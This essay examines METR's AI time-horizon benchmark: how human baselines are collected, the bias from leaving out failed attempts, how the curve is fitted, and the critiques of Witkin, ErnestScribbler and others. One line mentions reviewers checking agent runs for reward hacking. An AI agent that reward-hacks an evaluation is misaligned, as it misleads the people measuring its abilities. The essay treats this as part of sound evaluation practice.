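Kwa and colleagues count 558 human attempts at tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Of these attempts, 286 (51%) succeeded. An appendix to the paper gives 286 successes in about 460 HCAST attempts, which would be 62%. By either count, skilled and well-paid professionals failed a large share of the tasks METR had chosen for them. They did better on tasks that take only seconds, succeeding in 236 of 249 attempts, but METR had already dropped the tasks that more than one person failed.

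METR leaves all failed attempts out of its human times, whether the baseliner gave up after ten minutes, ran out of time or submitted a wrong answer. If nobody succeeded at a task, METR uses an estimate instead, as it did for 21 of the HCAST tasks in the paper.

Rein pointed out that a success proves someone can do the task in the recorded time, whereas a failure may only mean that the person was bored or the computer setup broke. METR's reviewers also saw people give up on tasks that seemed well within their abilities. Such failures are a poor guide to how hard the work would be for an agent. But many failures do mean that a task is hard, and leaving them all out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

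The time limit makes this worse. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, and according to the contributor, eight hours was in effect the cut-off for most attempts. The contributor compares two imaginary tasks. One takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with every time in between equally likely, and the other anywhere from 1 to 100 hours. If everyone stops at eight hours and only successes count, the two look identical:

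| | 1-to-10-hour task | 1-to-100-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean with no time limit | 4.8 hours | 39 hours |
| Geometric mean of successes within 8 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Share of people who succeed within 8 hours | 78% | 7% |

Only the success rate shows that the second task is much longer. An evaluator who reports times without success rates leaves out the best evidence of how misleading those times might be. Real tasks rarely have such extreme spreads, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and expect it to be greatest for their longer tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

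Success rates can mislead too. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their baseliners in the same way as for agents. The result was about an hour and a half, even though METR paid people to work for up to eight hours. That is shorter than the 110 minutes they found for o3, an OpenAI model of the time. Kwa and colleagues reject the conclusion that o3 had already overtaken the professionals, because they think their payment scheme caused many of the human failures. They are probably right that the human figure is too low, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing why each person stopped.

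Inspect has a quit command that submits a blank answer, which the scoring program would normally mark as wrong. If the evaluator saves only the score, a person who quit after five minutes looks the same as one who worked all day and made a small mistake. Asking baseliners for a short note on why they stopped would distinguish the two with almost no effort, and Inspect already lets baseliners write notes as they work.

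Statistical methods can also make use of failures. Survival analysis, for example, lets medical researchers count the time they observed patients who left a study before it ended. Similarly, a person who quits a task after five hours shows that it would have taken them more than five hours. Rein thought that METR would need more people per task to do this well. Kwa and colleagues had an average of three or four successes for each HCAST or RE-Bench task that had any measured times. METR's later comparison of different fields, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), used a simpler method and treated a task as longer if fewer people succeeded at it.

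### How good are published baselines?

METR's problems are easier to see than most because METR has published so much about them. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) assessed human baselines across AI research. They drew on earlier work about evaluating AI and on measurement theory, which studies how well a test captures the quality it is supposed to measure, to recommend how to design, carry out and report a baseline. They then turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines.

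They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though researchers often use them to claim "super-human" performance. A baseline can lack either quality without lacking the other. For example, if a researcher runs a careful baseline but describes it in a single sentence, readers can't tell that it was careful.

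*HumanVQA* audited 49 human baselines for image benchmarks. Of these, 47 reported a human score, but only one reported the screen resolution and only one reported the time limit. A software baseline would have a similar gap if it didn't report whether people could search the internet or use their own editor.

Rigorous baselines are expensive, and this is the best excuse for weak ones. One of METR's researchers, replying to the contributor's essay, put the cost of baselining at over $150,000, on top of what METR had spent on task bounties and on the systems for collecting baselines. The researcher added that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the statistical uncertainty acceptable. A university group with a new benchmark may not have that much money. But a small budget does not excuse poor reporting, because a researcher who has timed ten people can record in an afternoon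 who they were and what they were allowed to use.

### How HCAST measures up

The table below shows how well HCAST does at each of the three stages that Wei and colleagues set out. Its questions are based partly on the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard and partly on the problems described above.

| Stage | Question | HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Is the reference population clear? | Yes: skilled professionals without context |
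| Design | Are there enough people per task? | No: only a few successes for most tasks, and none for some |
| Carrying out | Do people and agents face the same conditions? | Mostly |
| Carrying out | Do people have good reason to keep trying? | No: quitting early could pay better |
| Carrying out | Are there checks for cheating? | Yes: screen and audio recordings |
| Reporting | Do readers learn who took part and how many? | Yes, though the paper gives two totals for attempts |
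| Reporting | Do readers learn about failures? | Yes, including the likely bias |
| Reporting | Can outsiders inspect the tasks? | Only a small share of them |

METR does best on reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify any unusual way of summarising human results, and Kwa and colleagues justify using the geometric mean on the grounds that it predicted agents' results better than the ordinary average. METR also released its data and analysis code, which allowed the contributor to reproduce the main results and test them in other ways. It reasonably keeps most of the tasks private, because developers might otherwise train models on them, by accident or on purpose. But this prevents outsiders from checking whether the instructions were clear and the scoring fair, and the 2026 revisions show that many tasks had unclear instructions or unfair scoring.

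The most important weaknesses are the small number of people per task and the incentive to quit. Hiring more people would make the time estimates more precise but would not remove the bias from early quitting. METR could weaken the incentive to quit by paying people for serious effort whether or not they succeed, or by assigning the next task only after an agreed amount of time. Either change would raise the cost of each successful attempt.

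### Has practice improved?

There is little sign so far of a general improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading AI models with *STREAM (ChemBio)* and found noticeable differences between what the developers disclosed and the standard's criteria. It suggested that developers could improve easily by adopting one another's best practices. The model reports came out in the spring of 2025, before the standard did, so the comparison can't show whether developers have improved since. The audit in *HumanVQA* is more recent, but it covers the benchmarks that one software package included in January 2026, regardless of their age, so it can't show whether newer baselines are better than older ones.

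An evaluator who uses Inspect no longer has to build a system for timing people, recording their work and scoring it in the same way as an agent's. The evaluator still has to find and pay the people, which gets harder and more expensive as tasks get longer. Rein explained that long tasks need people with more specialised skills, who charge more and fail more often. The effect is visible in METR's task set, where 6 of the 14 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times in the 2025 version, but only 5 of 31 did in the 2026 version.

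## How do human completion times become a score for an AI agent?

METR scores an agent by measuring how its success rate falls as tasks take people longer. An agent might solve nearly every task that takes a person two minutes, half of those that take two hours and almost none that take two days. Its 50% time horizon would then be two hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts only coherent pieces of work as tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

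### Fitting the curve

Each task has one human time, usually the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times. METR runs each agent on the task repeatedly, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR's more recent description gives six. A run counts as a success if it reaches the baseliners' target score. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and rescore them if necessary.

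Some tasks are closely related and form a family, such as building crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task that is the only one in its family.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β),

where p is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If a task's human time equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. A computer tries different values of h and β for each agent and keeps the pair that makes the agent's actual successes and failures most likely.

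The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve, but it infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so its results are in minutes and hours.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.7, with logarithms in base 2. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, because 30 × 2 × 2 = 120. The formula gives σ(2 × 0.7) = σ(1.4), or about 80%. The same agent's predicted success on other tasks is:

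| Human time | Doublings shorter (+) or longer (−) than the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | +4 | 94% |
| 30 minutes | +2 | 80% |
| 1 hour | +1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −1 | 33% |
| 8 hours | −2 | 20% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore about 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. Both horizons are calculated from the same h and β, so they are not independent measurements.

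A model with a 50% horizon of two hours tends to succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance at each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original analysis. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If an agent with a two-hour horizon fails a two-hour task, it therefore has less than an even chance of succeeding on a second try.

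### What if the human times are wrong?

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that time horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as baseliners typically differ from one another. An error of that size across the whole benchmark would be large but not absurd.

A task that METR lists at 120 minutes would then take people about 52 minutes (120/2.3). The agent in the example would still solve half of such tasks, so its true horizon would be about 52 minutes instead of two hours. Dividing both h and t by 2.3 leaves the difference between their logarithms unchanged, so the curve's predicted success rate for each task does not change.

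The doubling time, or how long the best agents' horizon takes to double, would not change either. If an agent released seven months later had a listed horizon of 240 minutes, its true horizon would be 104 minutes, still twice that of the old one. But agents would reach any given horizon about eight months later than METR's figures suggested, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings.

Errors in human completion times that grow with task length change the trend. Suppose the best agents' listed horizon rises from 15 minutes to four hours in 28 months, which is four doublings, or one every seven months. If the 15-minute tasks have the right times but the tasks listed at four hours really take people two, the horizon doubled only three times, or once every 9.3 months. If those tasks really take eight hours, it doubled five times, or once every 5.6 months.

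Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, argued in a note for METR (2026) that even errors of this kind would have little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the human times span a factor of roughly 10,000. That is about 13 doublings, so an error that grew steadily to a factor of two across the whole range would change the doubling time by only about 8%. The argument is weaker for recent progress, which covers far fewer doublings. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR consistently overestimated or underestimated how long those tasks take, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

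### Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1

METR's own revision of its tasks shows how much the recent trend can move. Time Horizon 1.0 is the version that Kwa and colleagues introduced. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR repaired or removed faulty tasks and added 73 from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks. METR published these estimates for the two versions in January 2026:

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
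|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. Among models from 2023 on, the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' horizons rose, which made progress look faster. GPT-5's horizon was 4.7 doublings longer than GPT-4's on the old tasks and 5.9 on the new ones, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

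The larger set of tasks made individual estimates more precise, but they were still rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. An unusually easy sample raises every model's horizon, so METR is more confident about the trend than about any single model's horizon.

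### How leaving out failures affects the score

METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times, which makes agents look weaker than they are. If METR lists tasks at four hours but a typical professional would need six, an agent that solves half of them gets a four-hour horizon when it should get a six-hour one.

ErnestScribbler estimates that accounting for failed human attempts would raise agents' horizons by 28% to 47%, so a listed horizon of 120 minutes would become roughly 154 to 176 minutes. Kwa agrees about the direction, writing that survival analysis would increase METR's measured task lengths.

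Kwa and colleagues thought they might be underestimating the pace of progress as well as the horizons, because the bias is probably greatest on long tasks. The effect on the pace appears to be small, since ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### Scoring people like agents

The online essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* starts from the baseliners' own 50% horizon, which it puts at 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. It argues that METR's usual standard makes AI look weaker than it is. METR measures how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops to 50%, but people's success rates also drop on longer tasks, and nobody has shown that people reach 50% at every length.

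The essay proposes a different measure, the longest task at which an agent still succeeds more often than the baseliners. This is the point where the two curves cross. If h and β belong to the agent and H and B to the baseliners, the human time at the crossing, t*, satisfies

log t* = (β · log h − B · log H) / (β − B).

The baseliners' curve is flatter than GPT-5's, so GPT-5 does better on short tasks and people do better on long ones. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, where both would succeed about 36% of the time. The crossing point had doubled every 1.9 months, much faster than METR's 50% horizon, which had doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

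METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5 exposed the problem with this measure. The model's slope was 0.40 and the baseliners' was 0.38, so the curves were almost parallel and crossed only at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The essay warns readers not to take this number literally and tries a stronger human baseline. METR's curve implies that its baseliners would succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded at 50% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 would be ahead only on tasks shorter than 36 minutes. The model could therefore be ahead at every practical task length or only on short tasks, depending on an unmeasured human success rate.

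METR replies that its payments, which could reward giving up early, caused many of the human failures. Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human horizon of around eight hours, the most time METR paid for.

The reply is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-5 had overtaken professionals. The eight-hour limit also undermines the essay's longer projections. The essay extends the baseliners' curve to tasks that take a month, finds a success rate of about 3%, and argues that AI should not have to reach 50% there to count as human-level. But nobody could finish a month's work in eight hours, so the 3% doesn't measure how often people would succeed if they had a month. The essay is still right that 50% is a convention and not a human success rate. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has not necessarily matched a professional given eight hours, who might succeed 30% or 90% of the time.

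### Is each doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They replaced the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted the curve to the models' results.

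On METR's tasks, difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. One possible explanation for the flat stretch is that baseliners spent time reading instructions on short tasks, which would lengthen the human time without making the task harder for an AI.

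Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by hiding about a fifth of the task families at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the models' results on the hidden tasks. They compared it with a version of METR's method that gives every model the same slope. Their curve predicted better on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. It changed horizons between 2 and 15 minutes the most, moving some outside METR's original confidence intervals, and made almost no difference for the strongest models.

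Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But when they plotted each model's estimated ability, rescaled but not converted to human time, the result matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at these tasks than of exactly how many minutes or hours of work a model can handle. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily on tasks longer than the current ones.

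### Which modelling choices matter most?

Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon METR had measured by March 2026, shows how much the analysis can matter for a strong model. Few tasks were hard enough to show where its success rate fell below 50%, so its horizon depended heavily on the shape of the curve. In a March note for METR, Alexander Barry reported how different choices would change the result:

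| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Changing the model's few failures on very easy tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter and almost doubles its 80% horizon, to more than two hours. This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so fitting a few failures there requires a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper. Barry also tried other reasonable types of curve, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to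 100%.

METR had accidentally made the problem worse by penalizing steep slopes in its calculation, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The private tasks, whose content METR has not published, make up roughly 85% of the benchmark. Leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by less than 10% for most models. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mostly because the model had done very well on the five public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the horizon when the benchmark has so few long ones.

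The adjustment for errors in human times is the least certain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual baseliners' times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of about four. The standard deviations of the log times are 0.78 and 1.05 respectively, so an expert estimate is less accurate than the time of a single successful baseliner. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert estimate because METR had no valid measured time.

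Even random errors in the listed task times can inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Suppose two tasks each take six hours, but METR lists one at three hours and the other at 12. The overestimated task is then among the longest in the benchmark, and an agent that solves it gets credit for 12 hours of work. Barry's rough correction lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the evidence is consistent with any reduction from zero to 60%.

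This correction and ErnestScribbler's adjustment for failed human attempts work in opposite directions. If both applied to the same model and did not affect each other, a 30% reduction followed by an increase of 28% to 47% would leave the horizon between 10% lower and 3% higher than before. They would nearly cancel only by chance, and neither addresses the choice of tasks, which Barry considers the largest source of uncertainty. That choice alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

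In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, none of which takes longer than about 30 hours. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### How secure is the trend?

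METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler instead allowed for the small number of attempts per task and for the tasks where nobody succeeded. This widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14% but barely changed the doubling times, which supports METR's view that the rate of growth is better established than any model's exact horizon.

Past growth is well established, but it does not determine future growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

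METR staff may also have given the hardest tasks to the strongest baseliners, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, a task listed at eight hours might take a typical professional 16, while the times for short tasks would be about right. METR would then have underestimated recent agents' horizons more than older agents', and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

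## Which people should the agent be compared with?

A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, but the same task takes some people much longer than others. Some of the difference comes from general skill, such as knowing a programming language well or being good at finding bugs. Some comes from context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from similar ones in the past, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. An equally skilled outsider needs time to work these things out.

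### METR's skilled newcomer

METR's baseliners represent a skilled newcomer to a project, who ideally already knows its main tools. METR hoped that such a person's times would predict agents' results, because models have probably memorised most of the background knowledge in training but lack knowledge of most individual projects. The comparison is also easy to understand, since many managers know roughly what a new contractor can do in ten minutes, four hours or a week.

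Most of METR's tasks need little context, which limits the advantage an insider would have. Even so, METR says its listed times are probably longer than an expert would need, because professionals know much more about their own projects than baseliners know about a test task. On the other hand, Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were much more skilled than the average software engineer, who would presumably have taken longer. Kwa wrote in a later note for METR that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster.

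### Contractors and maintainers on the same code

Kwa and colleagues measured how much an insider's advantage can matter by comparing maintainers with outside contractors on five recent problems from one of METR's own codebases. They split one of the five in two because it contained two unrelated problems. They recorded how long the maintainers took and asked the contractors to fix the same problems. Maintainers then scored each solution as if they were reviewing a colleague's work, giving it 1 if they could use it as it was, 0.75 if it had trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

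| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 9, second part (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the gap as 5 to 18 times. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12. The smallest ratio is too low, because after 113 minutes that contractor still had no fix the maintainers could use. The other two problems have no contractor times, and one of them took a maintainer almost four hours.

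Three AI models also attempted the problems, and their results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Problem 11 required only simple comments in ten files, yet no model completed it in about 30 runs. One of the models, OpenAI's o1, had a time horizon of 39 minutes. With the slope of 0.7 from the earlier example, METR's formula predicts that o1 would solve 89% of five-minute tasks but only 29% of 93-minute tasks. But the fit to contractor times was loose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 29 minutes, yet it got full marks in all five runs on the problem that took a contractor 69 minutes.

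### Was the gap due to context or skill?

Albanie, in a forum comment on the paper, treats the gap as roughly tenfold and attributes it mainly to the time maintainers had already spent learning the codebase. He adds that METR's staff were presumably also selected for being good at this kind of work. The contractors' questions suggest that both context and skill contributed. Some did not know what DVC, the codebase's data management tool, was, and others needed to remind themselves how a common statistical method worked. These contractors were supposed to represent METR's ideal newcomer, who would already know the main tools, but they fell short of that standard. To separate context from skill, METR would need a third group of engineers who were as good as the maintainers but had never seen the code.

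The models, by contrast, knew the tools but struggled to work within a large codebase. Kwa and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they changed a document-search task by replacing the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removing the relevant report's name from the instructions. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact name given in the instructions, which did not quite match the report's real name, and then guessed.

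The ratio of contractor time to maintainer time probably falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a contractor needs 75 minutes to learn a codebase and then works as fast as a maintainer. A five-minute repair would take the contractor 80 minutes, or 16 times as long. A four-hour repair would take five and a quarter hours, or 1.3 times as long. This is a simplification, but it matches the lower ratio on the 20-minute problem. It also suggests that it would be a mistake to apply the 5-to-18 range to day-long tasks without timing people on them.

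### One result, two headlines

If the range did apply, an hour of contractor time would equal 3 to 12 minutes of maintainer time. For an agent with a two-hour horizon in contractor time, the same runs and 50% success rate could be reported as "AI completes two-hour programming tasks" or "AI completes programming tasks that take 7 to 24 minutes". A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, so if horizons doubled every seven months, agents would reach a given horizon in maintainer time 16 to 29 months after reaching it in contractor time.

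A company deciding whether to give a repair to an agent or an outside contractor should use contractor times. A maintainer deciding whether to delegate a repair in familiar code should use maintainer times, and should subtract the time needed to check the agent's work from any time saved. In METR's experiment, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a solution, so delegating a five-minute repair would save very little time even if the agent always succeeded.

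Albanie argues that agents' disadvantage may shrink quickly. Maintainers build up context over months from old bug reports, emails and conversations, while the agents in METR's tests saw almost none of it. Models can read far faster than people, so he expects them to gain most of the benefits of onboarding once companies give them access to this material. That is plausible, but METR's experiment did not test it. An evaluator could test this by running the same agent with and without the project's records.

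### SWE-bench Verified uses a different reference person

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, also describes its tasks by how long they take people. Its times are estimates by contractors, who read each problem and chose one of four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. The estimates are for an "engineer who has had a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". Such an engineer knows the codebase better than METR's newcomer but much less well than a long-standing maintainer.

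Kwa and colleagues checked some of these labels by timing their own baseliners, who did not have those few hours of preparation. Four tasks labelled as under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues had used as the typical time for that range. Two tasks in the one-to-four-hour range took between two and three hours, close to the assumed two hours. Six tasks are too few for a precise correction, but the pattern is what one would expect if newcomers spend a fairly fixed amount of time learning the code.

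Changing the reference person can change the apparent rate of progress as well as the horizons. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. The stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Between the two models, the horizon doubled 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified but only 2.6 times on METR's tasks. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the short time estimates for easy tasks may explain the difference.

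### Average, median or best?

After choosing a reference population, an evaluator still has to decide how to combine people's results. If three baseliners take 2, 4 and 8 hours, the ordinary average is 4.7 hours, the geometric mean and the median are both 4, and the best time is 2. Kwa estimated that METR's listed times would be about 25% longer on average if METR used the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean.

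An advantage of the median is that it can account for people who fail. Suppose two more baseliners attempt the task and give up after ten hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is still four hours, but the median of all five is eight, because the two who gave up would have needed more than ten. This works only if more than half of the baseliners succeed and the others stopped because the task was hard, not because they were bored.

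Some evaluators use the best result instead, so the standard rises with the number of people they recruit. If they draw k people at random, the best of them outperforms, on average, a fraction k/(k + 1) of the population. This is because if one more random person joined the group, each of the k + 1 people would be equally likely to be the best. The newcomer would therefore beat the original best with probability 1/(k + 1) and lose to them with probability k/(k + 1).

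The table below also shows how long the fastest of k people would typically take on a four-hour task. It assumes that times follow a lognormal distribution, with the standard deviation of 0.78 in log time that METR (2026) estimated for its baseliners.

| Number of people (k) | Average percentile of the best | Typical best time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 4 hours |
| 2 | 67th | 2 hours 35 minutes |
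| 3 | 75th | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| 10 | 91st | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 100 | 99th | 34 minutes |

An agent that finished this task in an hour and a half would beat the typical best time of three experts but lose to the typical best time of ten. Two researchers testing the same agent against the same population could therefore disagree on whether AI "beats experts" because one recruited three people and the other recruited ten. With three baseliners on every task, using the best time instead of the geometric mean would also cut every time horizon roughly in half. The effect is much larger when the baseline is the fastest team's time in a security competition, since the best of 200 random entrants would be at the 99.5th percentile on average.

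The best result also depends partly on luck, because the same person works faster on some days than on others. Picking the best time separately for each task raises the standard further, since one person may be fastest at debugging and another at data analysis, and there may be no individual who could match all the best times. If an agent gets only one attempt at each task, comparing it with the best of ten human attempts gives the humans nine extra chances.

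An average or median is right for a claim about typical professionals. The best human result suits a claim that AI exceeds everyone available, provided the evaluator reports how many people took part. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using the best time and then the worst time on each task with at least two baselines, and they describe their findings as largely robust to such changes.

### Were METR's baseliners good enough?

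In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's human times are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. METR recruited its 140 HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin objects to using about three of them per task to represent "humans". He also argues that paying them by the hour rewarded slow work, and that the gap between contractors and maintainers proves that the times are inflated.

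A contractor can take 16 times as long as a maintainer on a five-minute task. This supports the claim that horizons measured in newcomer time overstate what agents can do for people who already know a project. A machine learning engineer who posts as kndjckt goes too far when he concludes from the gap that METR's one-hour tasks would take an actual professional with their usual tools only 10 to 15 minutes. The maintainers were working on their own code, and a very good engineer who had never seen it would also have been slow. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, so an insider's advantage on them should be smaller.

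The objection about pay is only partly right. At the rates METR later advertised, an extra hour of slow work on a four-hour task earned $100 but put a $400 speed bonus at risk, so slowing down paid off only if it cut the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. Witkin is right that someone with little hope of being fastest had a reason to slow down. But the incentive to quit hard tasks made the listed times shorter, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

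Poor motivation among the people tested weakens claims that AI has overtaken people. A forum discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, reasonably concludes that Claude Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with METR's existing baselines, but that this did not make it better than properly motivated software engineers.

METR's main defence is that the growth in horizons matters more than their exact length, so, as Kwa wrote, the most important thing was to treat human times consistently. Witkin replies that the errors may not be consistent, because specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. This is possible, and it would mean that horizons have doubled more slowly than METR reports. In the available timings, insiders' advantage from context was largest on the shortest tasks, which is the opposite pattern, but there are no comparable timings for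 specialist skill.

Witkin accepts that AI is improving at software engineering, but he says in replies to readers on Transformer, which published the essay, that the graph should not change anyone's beliefs at all. Errors in human times alone cannot justify that conclusion. METR's estimates rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 14.4 doublings. Suppose the longest tasks were listed at 18 times their proper length and the shortest tasks were right. Correcting this would remove 4.2 doublings and leave 10.2, so the average doubling time would be about 40% longer, but growth would still be fast. Witkin also objected that METR never calculated the uncertainty in its human times. ErnestScribbler has since done so and found little effect on the doubling time, though no such calculation can correct for recruiting the wrong people.

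Witkin's complaint about the word "humans" is more justified. METR's page still defines a time horizon by how long a task takes a "human expert", and only explains further down that this expert is new to the project.

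## How do agents compare with machine learning researchers given the same task and budget?

Time horizons are calculated by scoring each attempt as a success or a failure, but much machine learning research has no point at which the task is complete. Someone trying to make a model train faster can nearly always find another improvement, so the result depends on how much time, computing and money they use. Evaluators therefore have to give agents and researchers equal budgets to compare them, and which one does better can depend on whether the budget is set in time, computing or money.

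### Equal hours, equal computing or equal money

Suppose a person and an agent both try to improve the same training program, and a computer scores their progress in points. The person costs $150 an hour and spends a quarter of the time running experiments. The agent costs $30 an hour, including computing, and runs experiments constantly. After two hours, the person has 10 points and the agent has 40. After eight hours, the person has 60 and the agent has 50. The agent has 65 after forty hours.

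| Equal budget | Person's points | Agent's points | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours of work | 10 | 40 | Agent |
| 8 hours of work | 60 | 50 | Person |
| 2 hours of computing | 60 (after 8 hours of work) | 40 (after 2 hours of work) | Person |
| $1,200 | 60 (after 8 hours of work) | 65 (after 40 hours of work) | Agent |

These numbers are invented and exclude the person's small computing bill. The third row is relevant to a laboratory that is short of chips, and the fourth to one deciding whether to hire another researcher.

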